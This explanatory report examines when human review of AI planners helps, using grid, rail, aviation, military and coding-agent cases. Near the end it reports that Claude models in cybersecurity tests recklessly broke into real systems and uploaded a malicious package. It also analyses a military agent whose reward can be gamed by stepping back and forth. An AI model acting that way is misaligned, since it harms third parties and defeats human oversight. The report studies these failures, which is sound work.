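### Giving grid operators a choice of plans

GridOptions, a tool built for the Dutch grid company TenneT, simulates the results of actions but leaves the choice to the operator. It uses optimisation, not a trained policy, so it isn't a learned planning agent. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe a first version that covers nine substations and plans the next day's switching roughly as follows:

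1. It calculates the power flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations at each time of day, including what would happen if any single part of the grid failed.
2. It keeps arrangements that stay within the safety limits, favouring those that do so for longest.
3. It combines them into plans for the whole day, using many different weightings of line loading against the amount and complexity of switching.
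4. It groups similar plans and selects 20 to 30 that differ in which substations they use and what they do best.
5. A more exact simulator checks these plans, and the operator compares them in a table.

Fairly simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10–20%. The operator can choose between them using information that the program lacked, such as the crew on the northern line. But the table shows only what would happen if part of the grid failed, not how likely that is, so it wouldn't give her the 5% risk of a second overload. The plans also depend on next-day forecasts, which Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge are usually flawed.

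Variety also has drawbacks. Operators need to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it, and a new set every day could overwhelm them. The calculations also took too long. TenneT therefore began with a fixed shortlist of plans, which it could update about once a month, and the tool calculated only how each would perform the next day. This made the choice manageable but reduced the tool's ability to find new plans for unusual days.

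Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. All eight completed the 11 steps in the control room, four without help. They scored 90 out of 100 for completing the steps and 69.2 for trust, which the researchers call moderate. Usability scored 91.7 and reported workload was practically zero, but these figures come from only three operators, two of whom the researchers had picked because they did so well in the first part.

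The researchers describe GridOptions as a form of Evaluative AI and say that it reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. Their study doesn't test this, because its steps measured whether operators could navigate the tool, not whether they chose good plans, and none of the situations included poor advice from the AI. A scenario like the one with Hanover would be a better test. The researchers could make the best-looking plan depend on a line that is out for repair, tell the operators about the repair in the usual way, and count how many still chose that plan.

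## When does human review improve on the agent acting alone?

Human review improves on the agent acting alone when catching the agent's mistakes prevents more harm than rejecting good plans and taking time to review them causes. Even a mediocre reviewer is worth having if the agent is often wrong, but can easily make the results worse if the agent is rarely wrong. In experiments, people with the final say over an AI that outperforms them make the results worse on average.

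### What a review costs

Suppose an operator approves or rejects every plan. A share e of the plans are wrong, and she catches a share c of those, saving L each time. She also rejects a share r of the good plans, losing G each time, and every review costs d in delay. Review pays if

e × c × L > (1 − e) × r × G + d

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the reviewer catches 40% of wrong plans, saving 300 each, and rejects 4% of good plans, losing 20 each. Delay loses another 1 per decision.

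| Agent's error rate | Saved by catching errors | Lost by rejecting good plans | Delay | Net effect per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | +4.24 |
| 1.5% | 1.80 | 0.79 | 1.00 | +0.01 |
| 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −1.20 |

Review is clearly worthwhile when the agent is wrong 5% of the time, breaks even near 1.5%, and loses money at 0.5%. The break-even rate depends heavily on the cost of delay. If a line is already overheating and the delay costs 6 instead of 1, the break-even rate rises to 5.6%.

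*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a similar calculation for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The calculation uses the rates of misses and false alarms for each, how serious each kind of mistake is, and how often failures happen.

Rare disasters can reverse the result. Suppose the agent is wrong only 0.5% of the time, but one error in twenty blacks out a city at a cost of 30,000. The average error then costs 1,785, and review saves 3.57 per decision, about twice what it costs. This assumes that the operator catches 40% of disasters, the same share as of other errors. If she catches only 10% of disasters, the saving falls to 1.32 and review costs more than it saves. She might well notice a disaster as obvious as KataGo's lost rings, but she has little chance of noticing one that starts in a power transformer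 that nobody is measuring.

The operator may also not know the error rate. The net effect of review rises linearly with that rate, so she can use its average. If there is a three in four chance that the rate is 0.5% and a one in four chance that it is 5%, the average is 1.6% and review is just worthwhile. Ruling out a rate of 1.5% with 95% confidence would take 200 correct plans in a row, and even those would be weak evidence about a storm unlike any in the record. A new agent therefore needs review even if its error rate is probably low.

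### People and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measures differences with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

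| Combination compared with | Experiments included | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two | Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two | Creating something, such as a text | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two | People were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
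| The better of the two | The AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Approving or rejecting a grid plan is a choice among fixed options, and combining people with AI lowered performance on tasks of that kind. The combination did better on creative tasks, but that gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

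Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate why it matters whether people or the AI are better at the task. The AI was 73% accurate on both. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they must have rejected more of the AI's right answers than wrong ones, by 4 in every 100 reviews. At classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

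In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are fairly relevant to an operator who approves plans. But the experiments compared average performance on measures such as accuracy, which can hide a few very serious errors, and few participants had an operator's training. Comparing the combination with the better of the person or the AI alone is also somewhat harsh, because nobody knows for certain beforehand which will do better.

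Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

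Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis, AI that gave explanations was associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. This doesn't show that explanations caused the improvement, because the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Having people and AI handle separate parts of a task was associated with better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as ideas to test.

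### When the result comes many decisions later

Most of these experiments involved single decisions, but an operator may approve a dozen switches before she knows whether the evening went well. Parakh and Feigh studied this kind of delayed feedback with a naval game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026). Each of the 26 participants had five aircraft and seven minutes. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the participant's carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's.

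The timing of the defence had the largest effect on the score. The defence adviser tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but waiting and sending them gradually worked better. After a bad game, many participants kept much the same defence and delayed their attack instead, although the timing of the attack affected the score much less.

The study is small, and Parakh and Feigh identified the best strategy from the scores in these games, not from a proof. They also didn't compare the participants' scores with the AI's scores when it played alone, so it is unclear whether people improved on it. But the study gives a reason to doubt that an operator's catch rate will rise with experience. If she approves six switches and a line then fails at the evening peak, she may learn to distrust the wrong switch.

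Overruling an agent can also make its later advice worse, which the cost formula above leaves out. The advisers trained without a person involved, and Parakh and Feigh point out that rejecting a recommendation can put an agent in a situation it never met in training. For example, if a grid agent recommends switching the substation and the operator cuts the generator instead, the agent has to plan its next step after an action it would seldom have taken itself.

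### Why people who only monitor lose skill and attention

Operators will probably catch a smaller share of the agent's errors if they have little to do except watch. If that share drops from 40% to 10%, review breaks even at an agent error rate of 5.8% instead of 1.5%.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave several reasons to expect such a drop, drawn mostly from industrial plants. Even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making them write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Skills and knowledge also fade without use. At the time, former manual operators were monitoring many automated plants, and Bainbridge worried that the next generation would never acquire their skills.

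A person monitoring an automated system also lacks an up-to-date picture of it. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine doesn't have that time. She is also likely to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may require the most spending on operator training.

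Recent evidence from medicine is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to find growths in the colon. In examinations without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before they began using it and 22.4% in the three months after. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload could explain the drop.

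A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
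| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen's team found no significant before-and-after change in either group. The confidence intervals are consistent with a modest loss of skill but not one as large as in Poland, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. Neither result transfers easily to a control room, because the doctors in both studies still carried out every examination themselves, while an operator who only approves plans gets much less practice.

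Experiments with simpler tasks show that the effect can appear quickly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading. After 10 to 15 minutes, those who had used AI and then lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. This may have more to do with effort, since an expert's skill takes much longer to fade. Effort also matters when an operator has to take over.

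### Can better explanations prevent this?

One reply is that if an agent explains its plans well, the operator will stay informed and learn as she works. The curling experiment gives this some support, but the beginners in it solved the test positions themselves.

People seem to learn less from explanations they receive while the AI does the work. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people discussed news items with an AI. Their judgements improved while they had its help, but their ability to detect false items without it declined. Their ability to recognise real items remained stable.

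The work people do themselves seems to matter more. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) let people ask an AI for help with logic puzzles and varied the cost of asking. People asked for more help when it cost less. Those who asked did worse once help was removed, and those who put more independent effort into the puzzles gained more skill. Because people chose how much help to request, some of this difference may come from prior differences between those who asked and those who didn't.

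An explanation can help the operator understand why switching looks better than cutting the generator, but it can't give her practice in working that out, and it won't keep her attentive if the agent is nearly always right. Bainbridge suggested a period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice if that is impossible. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written at the French grid company RTE, also recommends regular training and manual problem-solving, and lists over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms. For the power line, an easy way to provide practice is to have the operator write down her own plan before she sees the agent's, at least on some days. Simulator practice can't include faults that nobody knows about, though.

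### Letting the agent ask for help

If reviewing every decision is impractical, the agent could request a review only when it is unsure. Grid operators may need something like this anyway, because rising demand and a falling share of controllable sources make the grid harder to run. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) cites a projection that Dutch energy consumption will grow by 30% between 2024 and 2033, while the share of controllable sources falls by about 40%.

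For the agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time, reviewing every plan loses about 120 per 100 decisions. If the agent instead flags 5% of its plans, and these include 60% of its errors, then 6% of the flagged plans are wrong, and reviewing only those gains about 27 per 100 decisions. The flags don't have to be very good, since reviewing the flagged plans breaks even if they include 15% of the errors, compared with the 5% that random flags would include.

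The agent still has to be uncertain about the decisions it is likely to get wrong. In Khan and Šiljak's tests, a flag based on disagreement between world models would have missed the slippery floor.

A 2021 competition tested whether grid agents could warn of their own failures. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, describe the rules:

- Each agent ran a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks, while an opponent disconnected a line about once a day.
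- An alarm used up one unit of the operator's attention. The agent could store at most three units and recovered 1.5 a day.
- An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, ideally 35 minutes before.
- Avoiding the blackout earned 100 points, and a blackout without a valid alarm cost 200. Naming the wrong part of the grid reduced the points for a valid alarm by a third.

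The winning agent got through 16 of the 24 weeks and gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts. The runner-up gave one before four of eight. The winner looked for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, simulated the best ones, and raised an alarm only if none worked. For the other three blackouts, its best alarm came only ten minutes ahead, which was too late.

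The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test. An operator would have answered all of these to get a useful warning of five blackouts. Some of the other alarms may have flagged real dangers from which the agent recovered. The limit on alarms also made the results look slightly better than they were. In two of the weeks, the top two agents' last alarms came at about the right time partly because the agents had no attention left for later ones.

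Marot's team then tried simple alarm rules on two other agents, one that took no action and one that used simulations to choose its actions. The table shows how many of 24 month-long scenarios had a successful alarm.

| Alarm rule | Agent that did nothing | Agent that acted |
|---|---|---|
| Warn if a line is out and another is overloaded | 14 | 10 |
| Also warn if losing another line would cause a serious overload | 21 | 13 |

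The failures of the agent that acted were harder to predict because it solved many of the problems that set off the alarm. Alarms may therefore not improve along with agents, since a better agent resolves the obvious dangers and the failures that remain are likely to be harder to anticipate.

The competition involved no real operators. It counted an alarm as useful if it came at the right time, without testing whether a person could have prevented the blackout. To do so, an operator would need enough time to understand the situation, an alarm that names the right place, and the skill to solve a problem that the agent could not. That skill is harder to maintain when the agent asks for help only in hard cases, because it handles the easy decisions that would have kept the operator in practice.

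### Letting a separate rule choose who decides

A separate program could decide whether to follow the person or the agent. Such mixed teams have a precedent in chess. Between 2005 and 2008, teams of people and programs consistently won tournaments open to both, although the programs could already beat the best human players.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) simulated this kind of team by pairing Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, with a version of Leela of about the same strength. Neither used search. When they disagreed about a move, a manager chose between them. The study tested three managers over 1,000 games against another program, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

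| Player or team | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team managed by a strong chess engine | 0.478 to 0.501 |
| Team managed by a trained network | 0.544 |
| Team managed by an oracle that could simulate the opponent's replies | 0.799 |

The network's input was the position without the suggested moves, so it had to learn which player tended to do better in which kind of position. It still chose better than the engine, which would have scored 0.942 playing by itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein think the engine evaluated each move as if a player as strong as itself would continue the game. An expert reviewing a grid plan could make the same mistake by approving a first step that she could follow up well but the agent couldn't.

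The advantage disappeared as the gap in strength grew. When Leela was somewhat stronger than Maia, the trained network and the engine still improved on Leela alone. Neither improved on the two even stronger versions of Leela. The oracle still made large gains, mostly by using the weaker player in a few important positions. So an operator who is much weaker than her agent overall may still be right at a few critical moments, but there is no reliable way yet to tell which ones.

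No people played in these games, and Maia only approximates a human player. To train the network, the researchers took each disagreement and played out both suggested moves to the end of the game. A grid company could do the same with the agent's plans in a simulator, but it would need a realistic model of what its operators would do. It would probably have to retrain the network whenever the agent changed, since Shoresh and Loewenstein trained each network for one team and opponent.

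### Reasons for human authority that don't depend on accuracy

People may want to keep control even if review makes decisions slightly worse, partly because they want someone to be accountable. Marot and colleagues argued in 2020 that running a power grid requires responsibility and accountability, which only people could reasonably provide. Someone has to answer to the households that lose power, whatever the law requires. But the person who answers for a decision needs a real chance to change it, and an operator who has five seconds to approve each plan has little control over the decisions they will be blamed for.

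Consent is a separate reason for human review. A patient can refuse a treatment even if the system recommending it is nearly always right, because the decision is about her own body. For a grid, consent is collective and less direct. Bainbridge expected people to remain part of automated systems partly because the public wouldn't accept high-risk systems without them. Public attitudes can change, but an agent's accuracy doesn't show that the people who bear the risk have agreed to it.

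Human review also helps when the operator and the agent disagree about values. The agent chooses switching over cutting the generator because someone set the penalty for a second overload at 300. No measurement can establish how much money it is worth to avoid an hour without power at a hospital, or which district should lose power first. A more accurate agent would predict the consequences better, but a person would still have to decide how much each one matters.

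This is a good argument for letting people set the agent's objectives, but a weaker one for having an operator approve every switch. She has no special right to decide which district matters most, and she may have only minutes to decide. A regulator or an elected body could set the priorities in advance, after a public debate, and the operator could step in for cases they didn't foresee.

With the numbers used here and an agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time, having someone approve every action costs about 1.2 per decision, or 12,000 over 10,000 decisions. Accountability may justify that cost, provided the operator has enough time and information to reject an action.

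## Which decisions are left to learned planners today, and which stay with people?

Companies have fully automated some decisions, mostly narrow, frequent ones whose mistakes are easy to correct. The only learned part of the software that makes these decisions may be a forecast. Most published work on learned planners for trains, aircraft and military operations is still done in simulators. The main exception is agents built on language models, which already run commands on real computers, sometimes without a person approving each command.

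### From assistance to autonomy

Scales of automation usually run from tools that only inform people to systems that act alone. The levels below come from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026). The last column applies them to the overloaded power line.

| Level | What the AI does | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Collects and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Cleans up meter readings |
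| 1: assistance | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Recommends switching the substation and waits |
| 2: cooperation | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Switches the substation while the operator watches and can stop it |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Switches at night with nobody on duty |

In EASA's classification, an agent that needs the operator's approval for every action is at Level 1. At Level 2, called human-AI teaming, the agent can already act without approval, so the operator's job changes more between Levels 1 and 2 than between Levels 2 and 3.

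Guidance for Level 3 is new. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft that covers it and reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August. The draft considers operations in which the responsible person is elsewhere or absent altogether.

EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the person could realistically perform their role when something goes wrong. It also suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. How much autonomy is reasonable therefore depends on the decision as well as the agent. The comparison below is rough because every field has easier and harder cases.

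| Decision | Time available | Can people undo it? | Quality of the simulator | Checking the result | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying balancing energy | Minutes | Mostly, with another order | Needs little more than a forecast of one number | Easy, within minutes | Mainly people who pay for electricity |
| Reconfiguring a grid | Minutes to a day | Usually, unless lines have already failed | Good physics, uncertain forecasts | Loads are visible, risks are not | Households and businesses |
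| Rescheduling trains | Minutes | Partly, but delays spread | Fairly good | Delays are visible, better schedules are not | Passengers |
| Keeping aircraft apart | Seconds to minutes | Only before a collision | Good for flight paths, worse for people and weather | Distances are easy to measure | Passengers and crew |
| Planning an attack | Often hours | No | Poor at predicting an enemy | Hard, even afterwards | Soldiers and civilians |
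| Running software commands | Seconds or longer | Depends on the command | A test copy may differ from the real system | Easy for some code, hard for side effects | The user, and sometimes strangers |

### The Swiss balancing autopilot

Electricity supply and demand have to match at every moment. When they don't, the grid company pays power plants to produce more or less, which engineers call activating balancing energy. Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, has two kinds. One is usually cheaper but takes about ten minutes to reach full power. The other is faster and more expensive, and Swissgrid adjusts it with a signal sent every second. Ordering the cheaper kind in advance saves money if Swissgrid has predicted the imbalance well.

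Swissgrid introduced a tool in its control room in May 2024 to advise on these orders. Operators were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help increase its use, then decided to automate the whole process. The tool began placing orders by itself in April or May 2025 (the company's documents give both dates). Operators now monitor the process and regularly check the results.

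According to Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), the autopilot performs 96% of balancing activations. The company compares it with its operators as follows:

| | Operators | Autopilot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the imbalance forecast (MW) | 81.23 | 51.14 | −37% |
| Slower, cheaper activations (GW) | 240 | 302 | +26% |
| Faster, more expensive activations (GW) | 192 | 139 | −28% |
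| Counter-activations (GW) | 51 | 56 | +10% |
| Projected annual cost (million euros) | 256 | 198 | −23% |

Counter-activations are orders in the opposite direction that correct for forecast errors. An operator watching the autopilot would see more of these reversals than before and might think it was doing worse, although the projected total cost fell. The weather or the market could also explain part of any difference between two periods.

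The autopilot uses machine learning to predict how far supply and demand will diverge, and then an optimiser picks the cheapest combination of products to cover the gap. Swissgrid describes no learned policy and no search through sequences of actions, so the autopilot isn't a learned planning agent in the full sense. It is good evidence that a control room will accept automatic decisions, but it does little to show that one should trust a learned planner like MuZero.

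The autopilot's main weakness is that it doesn't predict how the market will react. Until the end of 2025, Swissgrid penalised energy companies for deviating from their schedules even when the deviation helped the grid. Under a new pricing rule from January 2026, a company can earn money by deviating in the helpful direction. Suppose the grid is about to be 100 MW short, and the autopilot orders 100 MW. If companies also produce an extra 60 MW to earn the high price, the grid ends up with 60 MW too much.

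Swissgrid's forecasting model needed two years of past data, all of which predated the new rule. In November 2025, Swissgrid expected "fundamental challenges" and considered adding a second model trained on recent data. This model would do better in the few situations where companies react but worse in the others, so a third model would combine the two. Swissgrid also planned dashboards, alarms and joint training for its staff. The savings in the table date from before the change, so they don't show how well these measures worked.

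### Why switching is harder to hand over

A poor balancing order usually costs money, and the faster reserve can correct the imbalance within minutes. The autopilot also gets a clear measurement of its error every 15 minutes. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* notes that major or persistent imbalances can still endanger the grid, so this safety margin lasts only while enough fast reserve is available.

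Reconfiguring a power grid has no such automatic correction. If a switching action overloads a second line and that line disconnects, reversing the action may not restore the line in time. The result is also harder to judge, since one evening without a failure can't show whether the risk was 5% or 20%.

Carrying out the switch takes human work too. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes how operators at the Dutch grid company TenneT give switching instructions by telephone and coordinate with colleagues in substations and at other companies. Those calls take just as long when a planner needs one second instead of ten minutes.

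Their sessions in the control room also showed that operators' decisions depend heavily on how much time they have and how uncertain the forecasts are. A day ahead, operators have time but the forecasts disagree, so it's too early to commit to a plan. Close to real time, the problem is clear but there is little time to think. Koster and colleagues therefore propose different kinds of cooperation:

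- A day ahead, the operator and the AI look for plans that work under several weather forecasts.
- Within the day, they prepare a series of steps that the operator can take as conditions change, and the AI warns her if the plan stops being effective.
- After a sudden failure, the operator limits the AI's search to one region and less than five minutes, then chooses from the results.

In the third case, the operator can't compare many plans, but she can use what she knows about the grid to narrow the search. This design is untested. GridOptions, the tool TenneT's operators use now, gives them suggestions but can't take refinements from them.

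Learned agents for this task are further from live use. AI4REALNET, a research project on electricity, rail and air traffic, is developing three arrangements: AI that assists people, AI and people that learn from each other, and autonomous AI under human supervision. *AI-based decision-making for critical systems operations*, an entry in the EU's research database CORDIS, lists six planned uses. In early 2026, Bessa reported in *AINETUS* that the project had tested its components internally and planned to combine them that April on a virtual machine at the French grid company RTE.

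### Trains and aircraft

Railways already use software to suggest new routes when trains run late. Swiss Federal Railways' control system monitors traffic and offers dynamic routing, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. Such tools mostly optimise using models that people wrote. Some railways, including Deutsche Bahn with its dispatching assistant, are trying to make them faster and better. Researchers have also trained groups of learning agents to reroute trains, but they did so in a simulator called Flatland.

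Train dispatching is probably a better candidate for autonomy than air traffic control. A separate signalling system keeps trains apart, so a bad schedule should mainly cause delays. A dispatcher could also follow the route search in one method that Bessa describes, although its learned weights might need explaining. The method learns weights for the sections of track so that a fast, ordinary route planner gives answers closer to those of a slow, optimal one.

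In air traffic control, people still have ultimate responsibility for safety. The number of aircraft that controllers can monitor limits how many can fly, and forecasters expect traffic to grow by about 22% over ten years. Automated recommendations are easiest to review when they come long before the flight. Planners can balance traffic between sectors up to seven days ahead, which gives people plenty of time to check a recommendation, while a controller with two aircraft on converging paths has much less.

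Research on explaining advice to air traffic controllers is at an early stage. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, a 2025 conference paper, describes an agent trained to steer one simulated aircraft around one no-fly zone. At each step, the agent turns five degrees left or right, or continues straight ahead. The simulation includes no other traffic, no weather and no controller.

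The explanation is a bar chart of how strongly each input affects the agent's highest action value. Near the no-fly zone, the zone's coordinates have the tallest bars, which the paper presents as attention to safety. But the zone the paper describes is always in the same place, so the agent has had no chance to learn what a different position would mean, and its sensitivity to those coordinates could be close to arbitrary. A better test would be to move the zone and check whether the aircraft still avoids it.

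### Military planning

Published research gives some idea of how well learned planners work, but it can't show what armed forces use in secret. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes a US Army prototype for small-unit leaders that connects a planning app soldiers already use to a combat simulator. The leader can watch a simulation of her own plan or ask the system to propose one.

The first function worked in a simple test, where a simulated squad followed the route the leader had drawn. This could help her estimate travel times and likely casualties, but the simulator leaves out things that could decide a fight, such as taking cover in buildings or sending scouts ahead.

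The second function didn't produce a usable plan. Corbett used a desktop computer that costs $4,000 to $5,000 to train agents to attack an enemy squad of about ten soldiers in a mock village. All five versions finished training within six hours, the limit for being useful, but none met Corbett's standard for success. The version with the highest average reward, 8.66, killed no enemies.

Corbett thinks the agents settled too early on a mediocre strategy, but the reward table suggests a more specific problem. In the simulated mission, an agent that neither kills nor loses anyone is rewarded only for moving closer to the enemy, at 0.002 per decision. The penalty for moving away is only 0.0008, so an agent can gain reward by stepping back and forth. With one decision per step, 5,000 steps of slow approach would earn 10 points. Destroying a squad of ten earns 9.5 and risks losing soldiers. A leader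 who compared plans by their predicted reward could therefore choose one that never carries out the attack.

Corbett next proposes to start training from the leader's own plan and let the agent improve it, but this is still untested. The leader would have to think about the problem first, which may help keep planning skills in use. Corbett also planned to study whether the system saves leaders time and effort, but had not yet done so.

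Other research deals with limits that a planner must not break, for example by losing a crewed aircraft. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally likely situations, A and B.

| Plan | Expected reward | Chance of a violation in A | Chance of a violation in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
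| Cautious | 0.8 | 0% | 10% |
| Stand down | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a commander allows violations in at most 5% of missions. If the limit is an average across all missions, the agent can use the cautious plan every time, and all the violations will happen in situation B. If the limit applies to each situation separately, the agent must stand down in B, and the average reward drops from 0.8 to 0.55. A commander who approves "at most 5%" without knowing which rule the agent follows could be accepting twice that risk in B.

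Researchers tested seven learning methods, including a new one of their own, on five scenarios in a commercial wargame. An agent trained without limits earned the most reward but broke a limit in 44% of its test missions. Another met its limit on average but broke it almost four times as often as allowed in one scenario. Only the new method had an estimated violation rate of 5% or less in every scenario.

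A recommendation to stand down also needs an explanation. An agent might make it because every plan is too dangerous, or because it hasn't tried the cautious plan often enough to know whether that plan is safe. Bagci and colleagues calculate that the agent needs at least 59 trials without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a plan's risk is at most 5%. The commander should therefore see the number of trials alongside the recommendation. The risk measured in the wargame may still differ from the risk against a real enemy.

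These systems propose plans for people to approve. Autonomous weapons raise a more serious question about human control because they can select and attack targets without further human action. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for these weapons. The Science Diplomat (2026), in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, reports that experts have two years to write a text. Governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The decision to start drafting doesn't settle how much control a person must have over an attack.

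### Software agents and the approve button

Agents built on language models can edit files, install programs and send messages. Many ask a person for permission before taking an action that could have serious consequences. This arrangement, called a human in the loop, works only if the person reads the request.

The evidence on whether people check an agent's requests carefully before approving them is indirect. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, and warned that people stop paying close attention. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that, because a careful reader would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. Researchers could test this by inserting a few harmful commands in a safe test environment and counting how many people reject them.

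Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may be moving from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is similar to moving from Level 1 to Level 2.

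Agents could reasonably ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo. A programmer can usually restore an edited file from an earlier version, but deleting the only copy of a database, sending a payment or publishing a program is hard to reverse. The request should also describe the command's effect, since "run this script" gives the user very little to judge. The agent's written reasoning may help, though it can leave out what determined the action.

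Several incidents in 2026 showed that an agent can also be wrong about where it is acting. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

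In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, although Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

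Requiring approval might not have prevented this, because a reviewer who also thought the network was simulated could have approved every command. Blocking internet access would have worked even if both the model and the reviewer were wrong about the network. An approval step could still help if it independently checked each command's destination and warned the reviewer when an address was outside the test network.

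### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
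- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state

In general, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a Level 2 system could comply. (For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must confirm a match.) Stopping in a safe state may be difficult on a grid. If the agent's plan has two switching steps and the operator stops it after the first, she may leave the grid in an arrangement nobody has checked.

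Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, including safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. Aviation has its own rules, and EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 in response to the Act. Switzerland is outside the EU, so the Act doesn't govern Swissgrid's use of its autopilot there.

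### Should planners have more autonomy?

Swissgrid's experience is a good argument for more autonomy in frequent, low-stakes decisions. When the tool only gave advice, it achieved little because operators were too busy to use it. If they had to approve every order now, some of the projected saving of 58 million euros a year would probably disappear. Air traffic control and electricity grids also need more monitoring than their current staff can easily provide, and a person who must answer in seconds may delay a decision without improving it.

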